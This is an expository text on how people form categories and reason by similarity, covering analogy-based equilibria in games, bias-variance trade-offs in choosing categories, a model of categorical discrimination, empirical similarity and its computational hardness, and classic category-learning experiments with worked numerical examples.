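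In games, a grouping changes what players expect and therefore how they act, so it changes the data being grouped, which stay fixed in ordinary clustering. A grouping can last only if it still fits the behaviour it produces. Jehiel and Weber call a grouping that still fits self-attractive and one that no longer fits self-repelling.

Their example of self-attraction is a game in which each player wants to choose a number close both to a known value θ and to the other player's number. If r is the weight on matching the other player, the best response is

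(1 − r) × θ + r × (the expected number of the other player).

In the Nash equilibrium, both choose θ. Suppose instead that both players use two classes, one for values of θ up to 0.7 and one for higher values, and that θ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average values in these classes are 0.35 and 0.85. When θ = 0.65, a player who does not care about matching (r = 0) chooses 0.65. This is closer to 0.85 than to 0.35, so the game belongs in the higher class and the grouping fails. But if r = 0.5, she chooses 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.5, which is closer to 0.35, so the game stays in the lower class. The whole grouping fits the players' behaviour when r is at least about 0.29.

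Players expect similar behaviour within a class, and because they want to match each other, they behave more similarly. As r approaches 1, almost any grouping becomes self-attractive, provided the class averages differ. Two societies facing the same values of θ could therefore settle on different classes and different behaviour, and the data in each would support its own classes.

Grouping can also increase differences in behaviour. In another example, employers can monitor workers of three types. Type A workers never make an effort, type B workers always do, and type C workers do only if employers monitor them often enough. Employers see each worker's type but can sort workers into only two classes. Suppose that 40% of workers are type A, 40% are type B and 20% are type C, and that monitoring is worthwhile if the chance of low effort is at least 60%.

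- If employers group C with A, at least two thirds of this class make little effort, so employers monitor it. C workers then work hard, and their behaviour fits better with B.
- If employers group C with B, at most a third of the class make little effort, so employers do not monitor it. C workers then slack off, and their behaviour fits better with A.
- If employers group A with B, they judge C correctly, and C workers make little effort 60% of the time. The average for A and B is 50%, so A, at 100%, is closer to C and should join it.

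No single grouping can last, so Jehiel and Weber let employers differ in how they group workers. They prove that an equilibrium then always exists if there are finitely many games and actions. Suppose C workers, a minority, are indifferent between working and slacking when 30% of employers monitor them. In the equilibrium that minimises the overall prediction error, 30% of employers group C with A and monitor them, while 70% group C with B and do not. C workers make little effort half the time. Although all employers have the same data, those who group C with A believe the figure is 83%, while those who group C with B believe it is 17%.

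A similar contrast appears between price competition and quantity competition when the strength of the interaction between two firms varies from market to market and each firm groups neighbouring markets. Under price competition, a firm charges more when it expects its rival to charge more. Moving a market into a class with higher expected prices therefore raises the prices in that market, so it fits its new class. Under quantity competition, a firm produces less when it expects its rival to produce more. Moving a market into a class with higher expected output therefore lowers the output in that market, so it fits the class it left better. Jehiel and Weber show that suitable groupings are stable under price competition, but that under quantity competition no grouping of neighbouring markets shared by both firms is stable, apart from an exceptional case.

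The theory assumes that people group the data before they know which game they will play and cannot return to the data afterwards, since otherwise they could look up the relevant game. It also assumes that they aim to predict behaviour accurately, even where errors would do them little harm. Jehiel and Weber study only steady states in detail, so they leave open whether employers would reach the mixed outcome or keep changing their classes together.

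### Can analogy classes explain anything?

One objection is that a theorist could choose the classes after seeing how people behaved. *Bridging Level-K to Nash Equilibrium* (2022) points out that Jehiel's concept doesn't specify how to choose them. In the centipede game, this choice affects where play can end. If both players group the other's decisions together, play can end at decision 1 or decision 4. If only player 2 does this and player 1 keeps separate records, play can also end at decision 3. Player 1 then knows that player 2 would take at decision 4, so she takes at decision 3. Player 2 believes that she passes half the time, so he passes at decision 2 because he expects 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5 from passing and would get only 3 from taking.

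The theory still rules out some outcomes. However the players group each other's decisions, play cannot always end at decision 2, because player 1 would expect player 2 to take there and would take first. The theory also cannot explain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played once, since defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever they expect the other to do. Players' beliefs about average behavior in each class must also be correct, which makes the theory more restrictive than those that let players hold any prior beliefs.

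Jehiel replies that the classes are often part of the situation, just as players' information is. If an auction site publishes past bids without the bidders' names, bidders have to pool the bids of different people. In the experiment by Huck and colleagues, the experimenters similarly chose the feedback and so fixed the prediction in advance. *Coarse Agents and Intergroup Phenomena* (2026) also derives the classes from the situation, using which of two groups each player belongs to. Jehiel also suggests checking which conclusions hold under many different ways of drawing the classes, but concedes that researchers have done little of this. Neither reply helps much when people have detailed data and nobody knows how they summarise it.

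Deriving the classes from a further principle is more ambitious, but different principles give different answers. Clustering rules out many groupings in the monitoring example but almost none in the matching game when r is close to 1. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) selects classes by the payoffs they bring players. An earlier version, *Evolutionarily Stable (Mis)specifications* (2020), finds that coarse thinkers can sustain more cooperation and can coexist with rational players. The centipede game contains a reason for each result. Two coarse players earn 8 between them, while two rational players earn 2, but a rational player 1 facing a coarse player 2 could take 4 at decision 3 instead of ending up with 3. In *Cross-Validation Equilibrium* (2026), players instead choose their groupings using noisy data. If they can separate every situation, play approaches Nash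 equilibrium as the noise disappears, so coarse classes persist only while the data are noisy.

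## How coarse a set of categories should be

Noisy data can make coarse categories worthwhile for someone who chooses alone, too. Suppose a diner has drunk Barolo and Barbaresco n times each. Their average payoffs to her differ by d, and individual bottles vary around these averages with variance v. If she keeps a separate record for each wine, each estimate has an expected squared error of v/n. If she merges the records, her single estimate uses 2n bottles, so its variance is only v/(2n). But it now aims at the midpoint between the two wines, which is d/2 away from each, and its expected squared error is d²/4 + v/(2n). Merging gives the smaller error when

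d² < 2v/n.

Statisticians call this the trade-off between bias, the systematic error from treating different things alike, and variance, the random error from having few observations. With v = 4 and d = 1, it works out as follows:

| Bottles of each wine | Squared error, separate records | Squared error, merged record | Merging helps if d is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.41 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
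| 100 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

Merging two categories can improve estimates but worsen a choice between their members. Suppose Barolo averages 5 and Barbaresco averages 4, with normally distributed payoffs. A diner who merges them can only choose between them at random, whereas separate records of four bottles each would point to the better wine 76% of the time. Merging helps when she compares one of the two with something else, such as a house wine she knows is worth 3. After four bottles of each, a separate record wrongly puts Barbaresco below the house wine 16% of the time, while the merged average falls below it only 2% of the time.

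She may also struggle to tell whether to merge. The threshold for d equals the standard deviation of the difference between her two averages, so the differences she ought to ignore are about as large as those that chance alone produces.

### Sample size, noise and frequency

*Optimal categorization* (Mohlin, 2014) studies this trade-off for any number of categories. A person sees one feature of an object, x, and has to predict another, y. She divides the possible values of x into categories and predicts the average y of the past observations in the object's category. The optimal categorisation minimises her expected prediction error.

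For example, suppose the diner rates wines for sweetness from 0 to 1, and a wine's average payoff rises steadily from 0 for the driest to 10 for the sweetest. She has N past tastings, spread evenly over the scale, with a noise variance of 4. If she divides the scale into K equal categories, the mean squared error of her estimates is 100/(12K²) + 4K/N. The first term comes from differences between wines in the same category, and the second from noise in the category's average.

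| Categories | Squared error with 30 tastings | Squared error with 240 tastings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.47 | 8.35 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 1.42 | 0.25 |
| 30 | 4.01 | 0.51 |

The best number of categories is five with 30 tastings and ten with 240. Each category then contains 24 tastings instead of six, so the extra data make the categories narrower and the averages more reliable. If individual payoffs were eight times as noisy, she would need all 240 tastings to justify five categories.

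Mohlin finds the same pattern in general. The best category around a given x is wider if outcomes there are noisier, and narrower if average outcomes vary more between objects, if the person has more data, or if objects like x are more common. Frequency has the same effect in the two-wine example. If the diner has had one wine m times and the other n times, merging reduces the expected error for both when d² < v(1/m + 1/n). With 100 bottles of each, she should merge them only if they differ by less than 0.28, but with 100 of one and four of the other, the threshold rises to 1.02.

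*Categorization and Coordination* shows that wanting to agree with other people can also favour coarse categories. Suppose two friends have each had four bottles of Barolo and four of Barbaresco, and mind a squared difference between their estimates as much as a squared error. Merging the two wines into one category makes both friends' estimates less random, and the bias it introduces causes no disagreement because it is the same for both. They should now both merge if the wines differ by less than 2.45, instead of 1.41.

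### Why people may lump rare types together

A person may also merge types because she has fewer categories than types. In *A Categorical Model of Cognition and Biased Decision Making*, Fryer and Jackson (2008) model a decision maker who stores past experiences in a fixed number of categories and expects each new object to match the average of its category, called the prototype. Her experiences contain no noise, so a separate category for every type would be ideal. Since she has too few, she sorts her experiences to minimize their total distance from their prototypes.

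Their main example is an employer with three categories who has met 100 workers: 45 white workers with high skills, 45 white workers with low skills, and five Black workers at each skill level. Race and skill each count as 0 or 1. Two of the four types have to share a category:

| Types that share a category | Total distance from prototypes |
|---|---|
| Black workers, high and low skill | 5 |
| High-skill workers, Black and white | 9 |
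| Low-skill workers, Black and white | 9 |
| White workers, high and low skill | 45 |

In the first row, ten workers are each 0.5 away from their category's average skill, for a total of 5. In the second, 45 white workers are each 0.1 away from their category's average for race and five Black workers are each 0.9 away, for a total of 9. The employer therefore puts high-skill and low-skill white workers in separate categories but puts all Black workers in one, whose prototype is halfway between high and low skill.

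She then underestimates every high-skill Black applicant, although she can see their qualifications and has no dislike of Black workers. Such applicants may lose jobs or get lower wages. Black workers also gain less from acquiring skills, so fewer may acquire them, which would reinforce the employer's view. Here the minority is at a disadvantage because it is small, whereas in the standard theory of statistical discrimination, employers cannot observe skill directly and the majority could just as well be the victims.

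The result depends on the employer caring about race as much as skill. Fryer and Jackson justify this by assuming that she uses the same categories socially, where knowing someone's race or culture helps her predict what they are like. If predicting skill matters more than 1.8 times as much to her as predicting race, she does better by sorting workers by skill first, and she no longer misjudges anyone's skill.

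More categories can also make discrimination worse. With only two categories, the employer separates workers by skill because this gives a total distance of 18, compared with 50 if she separated them by race. Adding a third category leads her to group Black workers together.

Fryer and Jackson prove that a minority always ends up in coarser categories only under demanding conditions. One is that the number of categories must be close to or above seven eighths of the number of types. Otherwise, meeting a group more often can make predictions about it worse. In one example with four types and two categories, the decision maker first groups 70 objects of one type with 160 of a type that differs in one attribute. The 70 objects' distance from the category's prototype is 160/230, or about 0.70. When there are 90 objects of the first type, the best sorting instead groups them with 28 objects that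 differ in three attributes, and their distance rises to 3 × 28/118, or about 0.71.

Some evidence fits the model. In experiments with fictitious job applications, employers responded less often to applicants with distinctively Black names than to otherwise identical applicants with white names, and Bertrand and Mullainathan found a larger gap among more skilled applicants. In a 1998 study by Li, Dunning and Malpass, white basketball fans recognised Black faces as well as Black participants did, while white people who did not follow basketball did worse. The two white groups recognised white faces equally well. This suggests that contact helps people tell members of a group apart, but Fryer and Jackson point out that such studies do not test whether people judge unfamiliar individuals by the group's average.

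Sampling error and limited memory favour merging the same kinds of groups. For two groups of m and n observations whose averages differ by d, the total squared error from merging them is

d² × mn/(m + n),

which is small if the groups are alike or if either is rare. Fryer and Jackson's measure is proportional to this when attributes are either 0 or 1. A person worried about sampling error should merge two groups if this quantity is below the noise variance v. If she has ten times as much experience of everything, it is ten times as large, so she eventually separates any groups that really differ. Someone with a fixed number of categories has to merge something however large the quantity is, and Fryer and Jackson show that multiplying all her experience by the same factor does not change the best sorting. More experience would therefore correct the employer's view of Black workers if she had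 merged them for lack of data, but might not if she had run out of categories.

### Learning categories without knowing what is similar

A learner who can add categories as data accumulate may lose nothing in the long run. Peski (2011), in *Prior Symmetry, Similarity-Based Reasoning, and Endogenous Categorization*, considers someone who answers a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a certain customer will like a certain film, and learns the correct answer after each one. Her initial beliefs are symmetric, meaning they would stay the same if the customers or the films swapped names, so she starts with no reason to think any two films are more alike than any others.

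Such a learner still learns to reason by similarity. Under symmetry, whether two customers agree about a film is like a toss of a coin with an unknown bias, so every agreement makes further agreement more likely. If she initially considers all rates of agreement equally likely, the chance that two customers agree about the next film is 2/3 after one agreement and 4/5 after three agreements in a row.

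Peski then describes a learner who considers many theories, each of which sorts the customers and films into groups and gives every pair of groups a probability of a "yes". She initially gives some probability to every number of groups and updates by Bayes' rule, so she can move to finer groups when the coarse ones explain the answers badly. Peski proves that her predictions become, on average, as good as those of someone who knew from the start which symmetric distribution had produced the answers, provided that the number of answers grows faster than the number of customers and films. Any other method that is optimal for every symmetric distribution eventually leads to almost the same decisions as hers.

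Peski concludes that categorizing things is not in itself evidence of limited rationality. But the theorem does not guarantee accurate predictions. If every customer's opinion of every film were an independent coin toss, the best prediction would always be 50%. Symmetry also fails for things with a natural order. For example, anyone alive at 60 was alive at 50, so the two ages are not interchangeable. Peski notes that neither this learner nor the better-informed one satisfies the combination axiom, which Gilboa and Schmeidler used to derive similarity-based predictions. Reasoning by similarity therefore does not require that axiom.

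Experiments offer some support for symmetric beliefs when data are scarce. In one by Osherson and colleagues, 80 participants read that robins and bluejays use serotonin as a neurotransmitter, and 59 of them found it more credible that sparrows also use it than that geese do. A learner with symmetric beliefs could reach the same view if she knew only that robins, bluejays and sparrows are small and geese are large.

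### Overfitting and high stakes

Someone who distrusts her prior beliefs may prefer coarse rules even when finer ones are available. Al-Najjar and Pai (2014), in *Coarse Decision-Making and Overfitting*, model decision makers who use classical statistics, without a prior, and want robust conclusions. The danger is overfitting, or adapting a rule to accidents in past data. Suppose an employer looks for a trait that separates the successes from the failures among ten past hires, and that every trait is as random as a coin toss. Each trait has a 1 in 512 chance of separating them perfectly. The chance that at least one does is below 1% if she considers four traits, but 62% if she considers 500.

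In this model, how coarse a rule the person chooses depends mainly on how much data she has. Al-Najjar and Pai also find that she may choose a coarser rule when more is at stake. This is plausibly because she then wants to be more certain that a rule will work as well in future as it did in the past, and limited data can provide that certainty only for a small set of simple rules. If information were costly rather than limited, higher stakes would have the opposite effect, because more information would be worth buying.

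### The shape of categories under limited memory

Limits on information affect which situations belong together as well as how many categories there are. Kleiner, Moldovanu and colleagues (2025), in *The Extreme Points of Fusions*, consider a decision maker who learns only which of K categories a situation falls into. She can sort situations however she likes, even at random. They prove that at least one of the best ways of sorting uses convex categories, meaning that any situation between two members of a category also belongs to it. If she has at least as many worthwhile actions as categories, every best way of sorting uses convex categories.

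Four equally common wines worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 illustrate the reason. Grouping 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 gives averages of 2 and 3, while grouping 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 gives averages of 1.5 and 3.5. If the alternative is worth 2.5, the diner takes the wine only when it comes from the better group, so she gets 2.75 on average with the first grouping and 3 with the second. Whatever the alternative is worth, the second grouping is at least as good, because its averages are further apart.

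The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors had earlier described concepts as convex regions with a typical member at the centre. Kleiner and colleagues derive this structure from limited memory, and also from costly information if the cost is low enough. Even when information costs little, a person still uses categories because she has only finitely many actions and gains nothing by distinguishing situations that call for the same one. With limited memory, the theorem determines the shape of the categories but takes their number as given.

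Very coarse categories can make a decision easier, provided that a person uses several sets of them. According to *Coarse, Efficient Decision-Making*, a person choosing a film, for example, uses the least effort by combining many criteria that each have only two categories. Ranking 64 films by a single criterion requires 63 boundaries between ranks. Six yes-or-no criteria need only six boundaries, and if they count for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 points, they can also produce 64 different scores.

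### When choices determine the data

Most of these models take the learner's observations as given. The learner's predictions don't affect which objects arrive in Mohlin's model or which questions arrive in Peski's. Fryer and Jackson start from a fixed set of past encounters, although they acknowledge that real encounters are rarely a random selection. An employer who underestimates Black workers may hire fewer of them, and so keep the limited experience that led her to group them together. If she had met 25 workers of each type, merging the Black workers, the white workers, or the workers of one skill level would each increase the total distance by 25, so she would have no reason to single out Black workers.

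The diner's choices can also bias the calculation for the two wines. The formula for squared error assumes that she fixed the number of bottles in advance. If she gave up Barbaresco because her first four bottles were disappointing, her average for it is likely to be too low. She has a good reason to merge it with Barolo, which she has drunk 100 times, and merging might lead her to try Barbaresco again. But if a category's average depends on which menus she chooses it from, as in coarse Q-learning, more observations do not remove the bias.

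In *Categorization in Games*, Jehiel and Mohlin (2025) apply the trade-off between bias and variance to games, where the players' behaviour produces the data. A category must contain enough observations, and its members must be similar enough. Both depend on the players' strategies. One of their applications is the chain-store game, in which a chain faces a possible competitor in one market after another and decides whether to fight each one that enters. If competitors rarely enter, they have few examples of how the chain responds, so they have a reason to pool its responses across markets. They could then overlook that the chain has no reason to fight in the last market, where there are no later competitors to deter.

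## Learning the similarity function and the categories

A person has to know what to sort her experience by before she can decide how finely to sort it. The parent who pooled her records of past sitters with a friend's had evidence that sitters with cars are punctual, whether they are students or come from an agency. She can use that pattern in her forecast if she estimates the similarity function from the recorded outcomes, but not if the similarities are fixed.

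### Estimating weights from past outcomes

Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler (2006), in *Empirical Similarity*, give each attribute j a weight w(j) and measure the distance between cases i and t as

d(i, t) = √(Σ w(j) (x(i, j) − x(t, j))²),

where x(i, j) is the value of attribute j in case i. An attribute with a weight of zero has no effect. Similarity falls with distance, for example as s = e^(−d), and the forecast for case t is the similarity-weighted average of the outcomes y before it:

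forecast(t) = Σ s(i, t) y(i) / Σ s(i, t), summing over all i < t.

The empirical similarity is the similarity function whose forecasts come closest to the observed outcomes. If outcomes differ from the forecasts by independent, normally distributed errors, the function's maximum-likelihood weights minimize the sum of squared errors.

Suppose the parent's first sitter was a student without a car, who came 20 minutes late. The second came from the agency, had a car and was on time. The third, from the agency and without a car, was 20 minutes late. The fourth, a student with a car, was on time. The forecast for the second sitter is 20 minutes whatever the weights, so only the last two can tell the weights apart:

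| Weight on having a car | Weight on student or agency | Forecast for third sitter (actual: 20) | Forecast for fourth sitter (actual: 0) | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 278 |
| 0 | 9 | 0.9 | 19.1 | 728 |
| 9 | 9 | 10.0 | 11.3 | 227 |
| 9 | 0 | 19.1 | 1.8 | 4 |

The car gets a high weight and the type of sitter gets none. Raising the car's weight further would improve the fit, because no sitter is an exception to the pattern. With noisier data, a moderate weight can be best, because a very high one leaves few cases to average.

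Gilboa and colleagues also provide a statistical test of whether an attribute's weight is zero, though four sitters are far too few for it. Lieberman (2010) proved in *Asymptotic Theory for Empirical Similarity Models* that the estimated weights approach the true ones as data accumulate, if the outcomes follow the similarity formula.

That condition is plausible for some prices. If everyone values a house by what similar houses sold for, and they agree, it will sell for the similarity-weighted average of those prices. But a sitter's punctuality doesn't depend on anyone's forecast, so the formula is only a tool for predicting it.

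The weights can also produce categories. An infinite weight on a wine's region and zero weights on everything else give the diner's average for each region. Estimating the weights can therefore reveal categories, but only those whose members match exactly on certain attributes.

No choice of weights lets the formula continue a trend. If an outcome was 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in successive years, the forecast for the sixth year cannot exceed 5. Gilboa and colleagues mostly attribute this limitation to the combination axiom, which prevents two sets of cases from supporting a new conclusion when combined.

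### Second-order induction

Argenziano and Gilboa (2019), in *Second-Order Induction in Prediction Problems*, call forecasting from similar cases first-order induction and learning what makes cases similar second-order induction. Their learner takes each past case out of the record in turn, forecasts it from all the others and notes the squared error. She also pays a fixed cost c for each attribute she uses, because she has to observe and remember it. She looks for the weights that minimise

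mean squared error + c × (number of attributes with a positive weight).

Suppose the diner has drunk four wines with sweetness 0, 1, 3 and 4. The two drier ones were worth 0 to her and the two sweeter ones 1. Argenziano and Gilboa let similarity fall with squared distance, here as e^(−w × (difference in sweetness)²). If w = 0, she forecasts each wine's value from the plain average of the other three, and the mean squared error is 0.44. The error falls to 0.23 at w = 0.1 and to 0.001 at w = 1, where each wine's forecast comes almost entirely from its nearest neighbour. Attending to sweetness is therefore worthwhile if the penalty for doing so is less than about 0.44.

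If w is infinite, however, no wine resembles any other, and she has to use a default forecast, with an error of at least 0.25. With a finite w, she can bring the error as close to zero as she likes but never to zero, so no weight is best. Argenziano and Gilboa therefore study all the similarity functions that come within a small margin of the lowest possible total.

### When learners agree and when they do not

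Two people with the same records will agree on which attributes matter if there are few attributes, many observations and a stable relationship between the attributes and the outcome. More exactly, suppose that the outcome is a continuous function of a fixed set of attributes, and that observations are independent and cover every combination of their values. If the cost c is positive but small enough, then with enough data almost every nearly optimal similarity function uses exactly the attributes that affect the outcome. People may still weight these attributes differently, but all the weights will be high, so everyone relies on cases very close to the new one and makes nearly the same forecast.

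The learner needn't know that such a function exists. Argenziano and Gilboa use the example of boiling water. Anyone can repeat the experiment as often as they like, and people who do will find that temperature and air pressure matter and the experimenter's name does not.

Revolutions are different, because there have been few of them and scholars can always propose another military, economic or social factor. For situations like this, Argenziano and Gilboa prove that if the number of attributes grows fast enough relative to the number of cases, there will almost certainly be two similarity functions that fit about equally well but use different sets of attributes, with no nearly optimal function that combines the two sets.

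If the employer who searched ten past hires for a telling trait considers 2,000 random traits, the chance that at least two of them perfectly separate the successes from the failures is about 90%. Either trait fits the record without error, so nobody would make the effort to attend to both. Two employers who settle on different traits will then disagree about half of all new applicants, even though they have the same files.

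Similarity-based forecasts are harder to overfit than a linear regression, which can match any record exactly if it has enough variables. A similarity-based learner must forecast each case from the outcomes of the others. If the record contains only one success and one failure, she forecasts each from the other and is wrong both times, however many attributes she considers.

The two theorems differ in the number of attributes, and only the first assumes a fixed relationship between attributes and outcomes. Experts may therefore disagree about revolutions because they have too few cases or because there is no stable law to find.

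### Regularities that are hard to find

Even when one similarity function is clearly the best, finding it may take too long. Argenziano and Gilboa prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights keep the error plus the penalty for the attributes used at or below a given level. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, and such an algorithm for one of these problems would yield one for all of them.

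The proof supposes that every good sitter on record has at least one of many possible merits and that the bad sitters have none. To tell the two groups apart, the parent must attend to enough merits that every good sitter has at least one of them, but she wants to attend to as few as possible. Choosing the smallest such set is the set-cover problem, which is NP-complete. The difficulty comes from the fixed penalty for each attribute, and Argenziano and Gilboa note that the theorem might fail without it.

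In *Fact-Free Learning*, Aragones, Gilboa and colleagues (2005) had proved a similar result for linear regression. They showed that, for every positive share, it is NP-complete to decide whether some set of k available variables explains at least that share of the variation in an outcome. Checking every set of 13 variables out of 100 would require about 7 × 10¹⁵ regressions, which would take more than 22 years at ten million per second.

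Aragones and colleagues use "fact-free learning" to mean noticing a pattern in what one already knows. In their example, a man asks a woman for cases of war between two democracies. She can think of hardly any and changes her mind about a related question, although he has told her no new facts. She knew about the wars but had sorted them by date and place instead of by type of government. The pattern was hard for her to find but easy to check once he pointed it out, like the solution to an NP-complete problem.

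If people cannot examine every combination of attributes, they may improve their current rule by adding, dropping or replacing one attribute at a time. Two people who start with different rules can then continue to hold different rules however long they search, even if they have the same information. Aragones and colleagues also suggest that a person who overlooked a pattern in information she already had will feel more strongly that she should have known than someone who lacked a fact.

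NP-completeness concerns the worst case as problems grow, so the theorems do not show that ordinary problems are hard. A person considering three attributes, for example, has only eight sets of them to compare. The theorems also do not rule out a shortcut that usually finds a good rule. Many NP-complete problems are hard even to approximate, but Aragones and colleagues did not establish whether this one is.

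People can also have difficulty with problems far too small for the theorems to apply. Twenty attributes give about a million sets, too many for a person to search but few enough for a computer to search quickly. The hardness results explain why even careful and well-equipped people may miss a useful pattern, but not which patterns people look for.

### Six ways to sort eight objects

The classic evidence on how people learn which attributes matter comes from an experiment by Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins in 1961. They used eight objects, each a square or a triangle, dark or light, and large or small. Participants sorted them into two categories of four and heard after every answer whether it was right. There were six ways of dividing the objects:

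| Type | How the attributes determine the category | Similarity within the category |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One attribute decides | 48.7% |
| 2 | Two attributes decide jointly, and neither helps alone | 39.2% |
| 3 | Two attributes each point the right way for six of the eight objects | 44.0% |
| 4 | All three attributes each point the right way for six, and the majority decides | 45.6% |
| 5 | One attribute points the right way for six, and the other two do not help alone | 40.8% |
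| 6 | Changing any one attribute changes the category | 36.3% |

The last column shows how hard each type should be for someone who relies on similarity alone, assuming that every attribute has a weight of 1 and similarity is e^(−d). An object's similarities to the other seven add up to about 2.01, and the column gives the average share of that total that comes from the object's own category. On this measure, the order from easiest to hardest is 1, 4, 3, 5, 2, 6.

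With shapes, people found type 1 easiest, then type 2, then types 3 to 5, which were about equally hard, and type 6 hardest. In a later replication, average errors ranged from 2% for type 1 to 20% for type 6 (data reproduced in Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues, 2025, *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*).

Learning the attribute weights can explain why type 2 is easier than its similarity share suggests. If size is the irrelevant attribute, setting its weight to zero raises the share for type 2 from 39% to 50%. Type 6 has no irrelevant attribute to ignore. Nosofsky and Palmeri found further evidence in a 1996 experiment that replaced the shapes with colours differing in hue, saturation and brightness, which people find difficult to attend to separately. The order of difficulty became 1, 4, 3, 5, 2, 6, as similarity alone implies.

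### The case-based rule on the six problems

Pape and Kurtz (2013), in *Evaluating Case-based Decision Theory*, wrote a program that follows the case-based rule and ran it on both versions of the task. The objects were the problems and the two categories were the acts. A correct answer had a utility of 1 and a wrong answer 0, and the program measured these utilities against an aspiration level. They compared the program's errors with people's over 25 blocks of 16 trials for each of the six types.

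The original rule learned far too fast, making at most ten mistakes and none after the first sixteen trials. Pape and Kurtz therefore let the program recall each past case only with a certain probability. For the shapes, a recall probability of 0.7 fitted best. A version that sometimes failed to store a case, but recalled every case it stored, fitted much worse.

They also let the program adjust its attribute weights. After a correct answer, it lowers the weights of attributes on which the current object differs from similar past ones, since those differences didn't lead to a mistake. After a mistake, it raises those weights. Adjusting the weights improved the fit for the shapes but not for the colours, as one would expect if people cannot attend to hue or brightness separately.

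The best-fitting aspiration level was 0.80 for the shapes and 0.85 for the colours, as if people aimed to be right 80 to 85 percent of the time. At 0.80, a correct answer adds 0.2 to a category's score and a mistake subtracts 0.8, so one remembered mistake cancels four equally relevant successes. Participants were not asked what they were aiming for. A fitted value below 0.5, the accuracy of guessing, or above 1 would have counted against the model, but a value between the two is only weak evidence that people have such a target.

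The program reproduced the main order of difficulty in both experiments. With the shapes, however, the advantage of type 2 appeared later than in people, and type 6 eventually became as easy as the others. Both discrepancies shrank when the aspiration level started at 0.7 and rose during the task, much as in the theory of realistic but ambitious aspirations. The overall error was slightly larger with this change.

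Adding past results and averaging them fitted the average data about equally well. Pape and Kurtz prefer adding because, in a few simulated runs, the averaging program put all eight objects in the same category and its error rate stayed at 50%, which they consider unlike human behaviour.

The case-based rule is a reasonable account of how people learn these categories, but ALCOVE, an older psychological model, still fits better. ALCOVE stores each distinct object once and learns from its errors how strongly to connect objects to categories and how much attention to give each attribute. Its mean squared error was 0.06 for the shapes and 0.10 for the colours, compared with 0.17 for the case-based program on both.

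Similarity also helps little in this task. A program that treated different objects as unrelated learned all six types as fast as people learn the easiest one. The same eight objects kept coming back, so the program soon had a record of each. Similarity matters more when new objects keep arriving, as they do in most of the decisions that case-based theory was meant for.

### Learning which attributes predict the better option

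When people choose between two options, how they combine the options' attributes depends on what they know about those attributes. Jagadish and colleagues analyse experiments by Binz and colleagues in which participants chose between options with several attributes and learned after each choice which option had scored higher. Participants who knew how the attributes ranked in importance, but not whether high values were good or bad, mostly relied on a single attribute. Those who knew which values were good, but not which attributes mattered most, weighted the attributes equally. Those who knew neither used a weighted combination and had to learn the weights from the results.

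Suppose a parent compares two sitters on experience and distance from her home. If she knows only that experience is good and distance is bad, she can sensibly start with equal weights, because she has no evidence for any others. Weights estimated from a handful of evenings could easily lead to worse choices. The participants' strategies therefore seem to reflect what they could know as well as their limited ability to calculate.

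Experiments on learning functions test how people generalise across a range of similar options. Participants see pairs of numbers, an input and an output, and then estimate the output for new inputs. They are more accurate between the inputs they have seen than beyond them, and learn rising straight lines more easily than falling or curved ones. In an experiment by Kwantes and Neal, people who had seen inputs from 30 to 70 estimated outputs for inputs from 0 to 100. Their estimates tended to be too low outside the range they had seen.

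The preference for rising lines is a problem for an account based only on similarity. A seller whose profit has risen with each increase in price may expect a still higher profit at the next price. A similarity-weighted average of past profits can never exceed the best profit so far, so it would predict caution outside the familiar range, but not that people expect a trend to continue. However, participants in these experiments make forecasts instead of choices, so the results do not show how people would explore many options with unknown rewards.

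### Rules, stored examples and mixtures

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether people generalise by rules or by similarity. In *Unifying Principles of Generalization* (2025), Wu, Meder and Schulz trace the debate from early work on concepts and functions to research on learning from rewards. A person who follows a rule needs only the attributes the rule mentions, while a person who compares a new object with stored examples may use all of the object's attributes.

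In *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022) describe a task that separates rule-based from exemplar-based generalization. A learner sees a green diamond called a "dax", and a purple circle and a purple diamond both called "feps", and must then name a green circle. Someone looking for a rule notices that feps can have either shape, infers that colour determines the name, and calls the green circle a dax. Someone who counts shared attributes cannot decide, because the green circle shares its colour with the dax and its shape with the purple circle. According to Dasgupta and colleagues, people typically say dax.

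Learning the weights largely removes this difference. When the learner predicts each of the three objects from the other two, the mean squared error is about 0.33 with a high weight on colour alone, 0.5 with no weights and 0.75 with a high weight on shape alone. So unless attending to colour takes a lot of effort, a learner who stores examples also calls the green circle a dax. The task tests whether people change the weights they give to attributes, and people who do can behave like rule users while still storing every case.

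Models based on stored examples have usually explained the learning of artificial categories better than prototype models, especially when the categories had complicated boundaries. But *Automatic Adaptation to Concept Complexity and Subjective Natural Concepts* (Bennett and Gobet, 2025) cites a 2020 study by Battleday and colleagues in which this advantage disappeared. That study used 10,000 natural images and more than 500,000 human decisions. Results from eight geometric shapes may therefore be a poor guide to how people sort restaurants or sitters.

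Some mixed models let the representation vary with the problem. SUSTAIN, which Bennett and Gobet review, starts with few clusters and adds one when an object is surprising, for example because the model's prediction was wrong. A simple category may need only one cluster, which works like a prototype, while an exception can have its own cluster. Bennett and Gobet's own model, CogAct, builds up familiar patterns, or chunks, in memory. They apply it to artificial categories and to literature, chess and music without changing its structure, and use it to simulate how individual listeners judge pieces of music.

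Jagadish and colleagues had a language model generate about 10,000 classification problems that resemble everyday ones, such as telling healthy from unhealthy food by its sodium, fat and protein. They trained a neural network to learn new problems of this kind from a few examples. In data from a replication of the six-problem experiment, this network was the best model for an estimated 43% of people, and a model that forms clusters was best for 41%. In another experiment, with six attributes, the network was best for 32%, a stored-example model for 24% and a rule-based model for 20%.

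No single account has a majority in these figures. People's methods may also change with experience. In the experiment with six attributes, early choices looked more like comparisons with prototypes and later ones more like comparisons with stored examples. The network shifted in a similar way. Its success suggests that people learn in ways that suit the problems they commonly meet, but a good fit does not show what they keep in memory.

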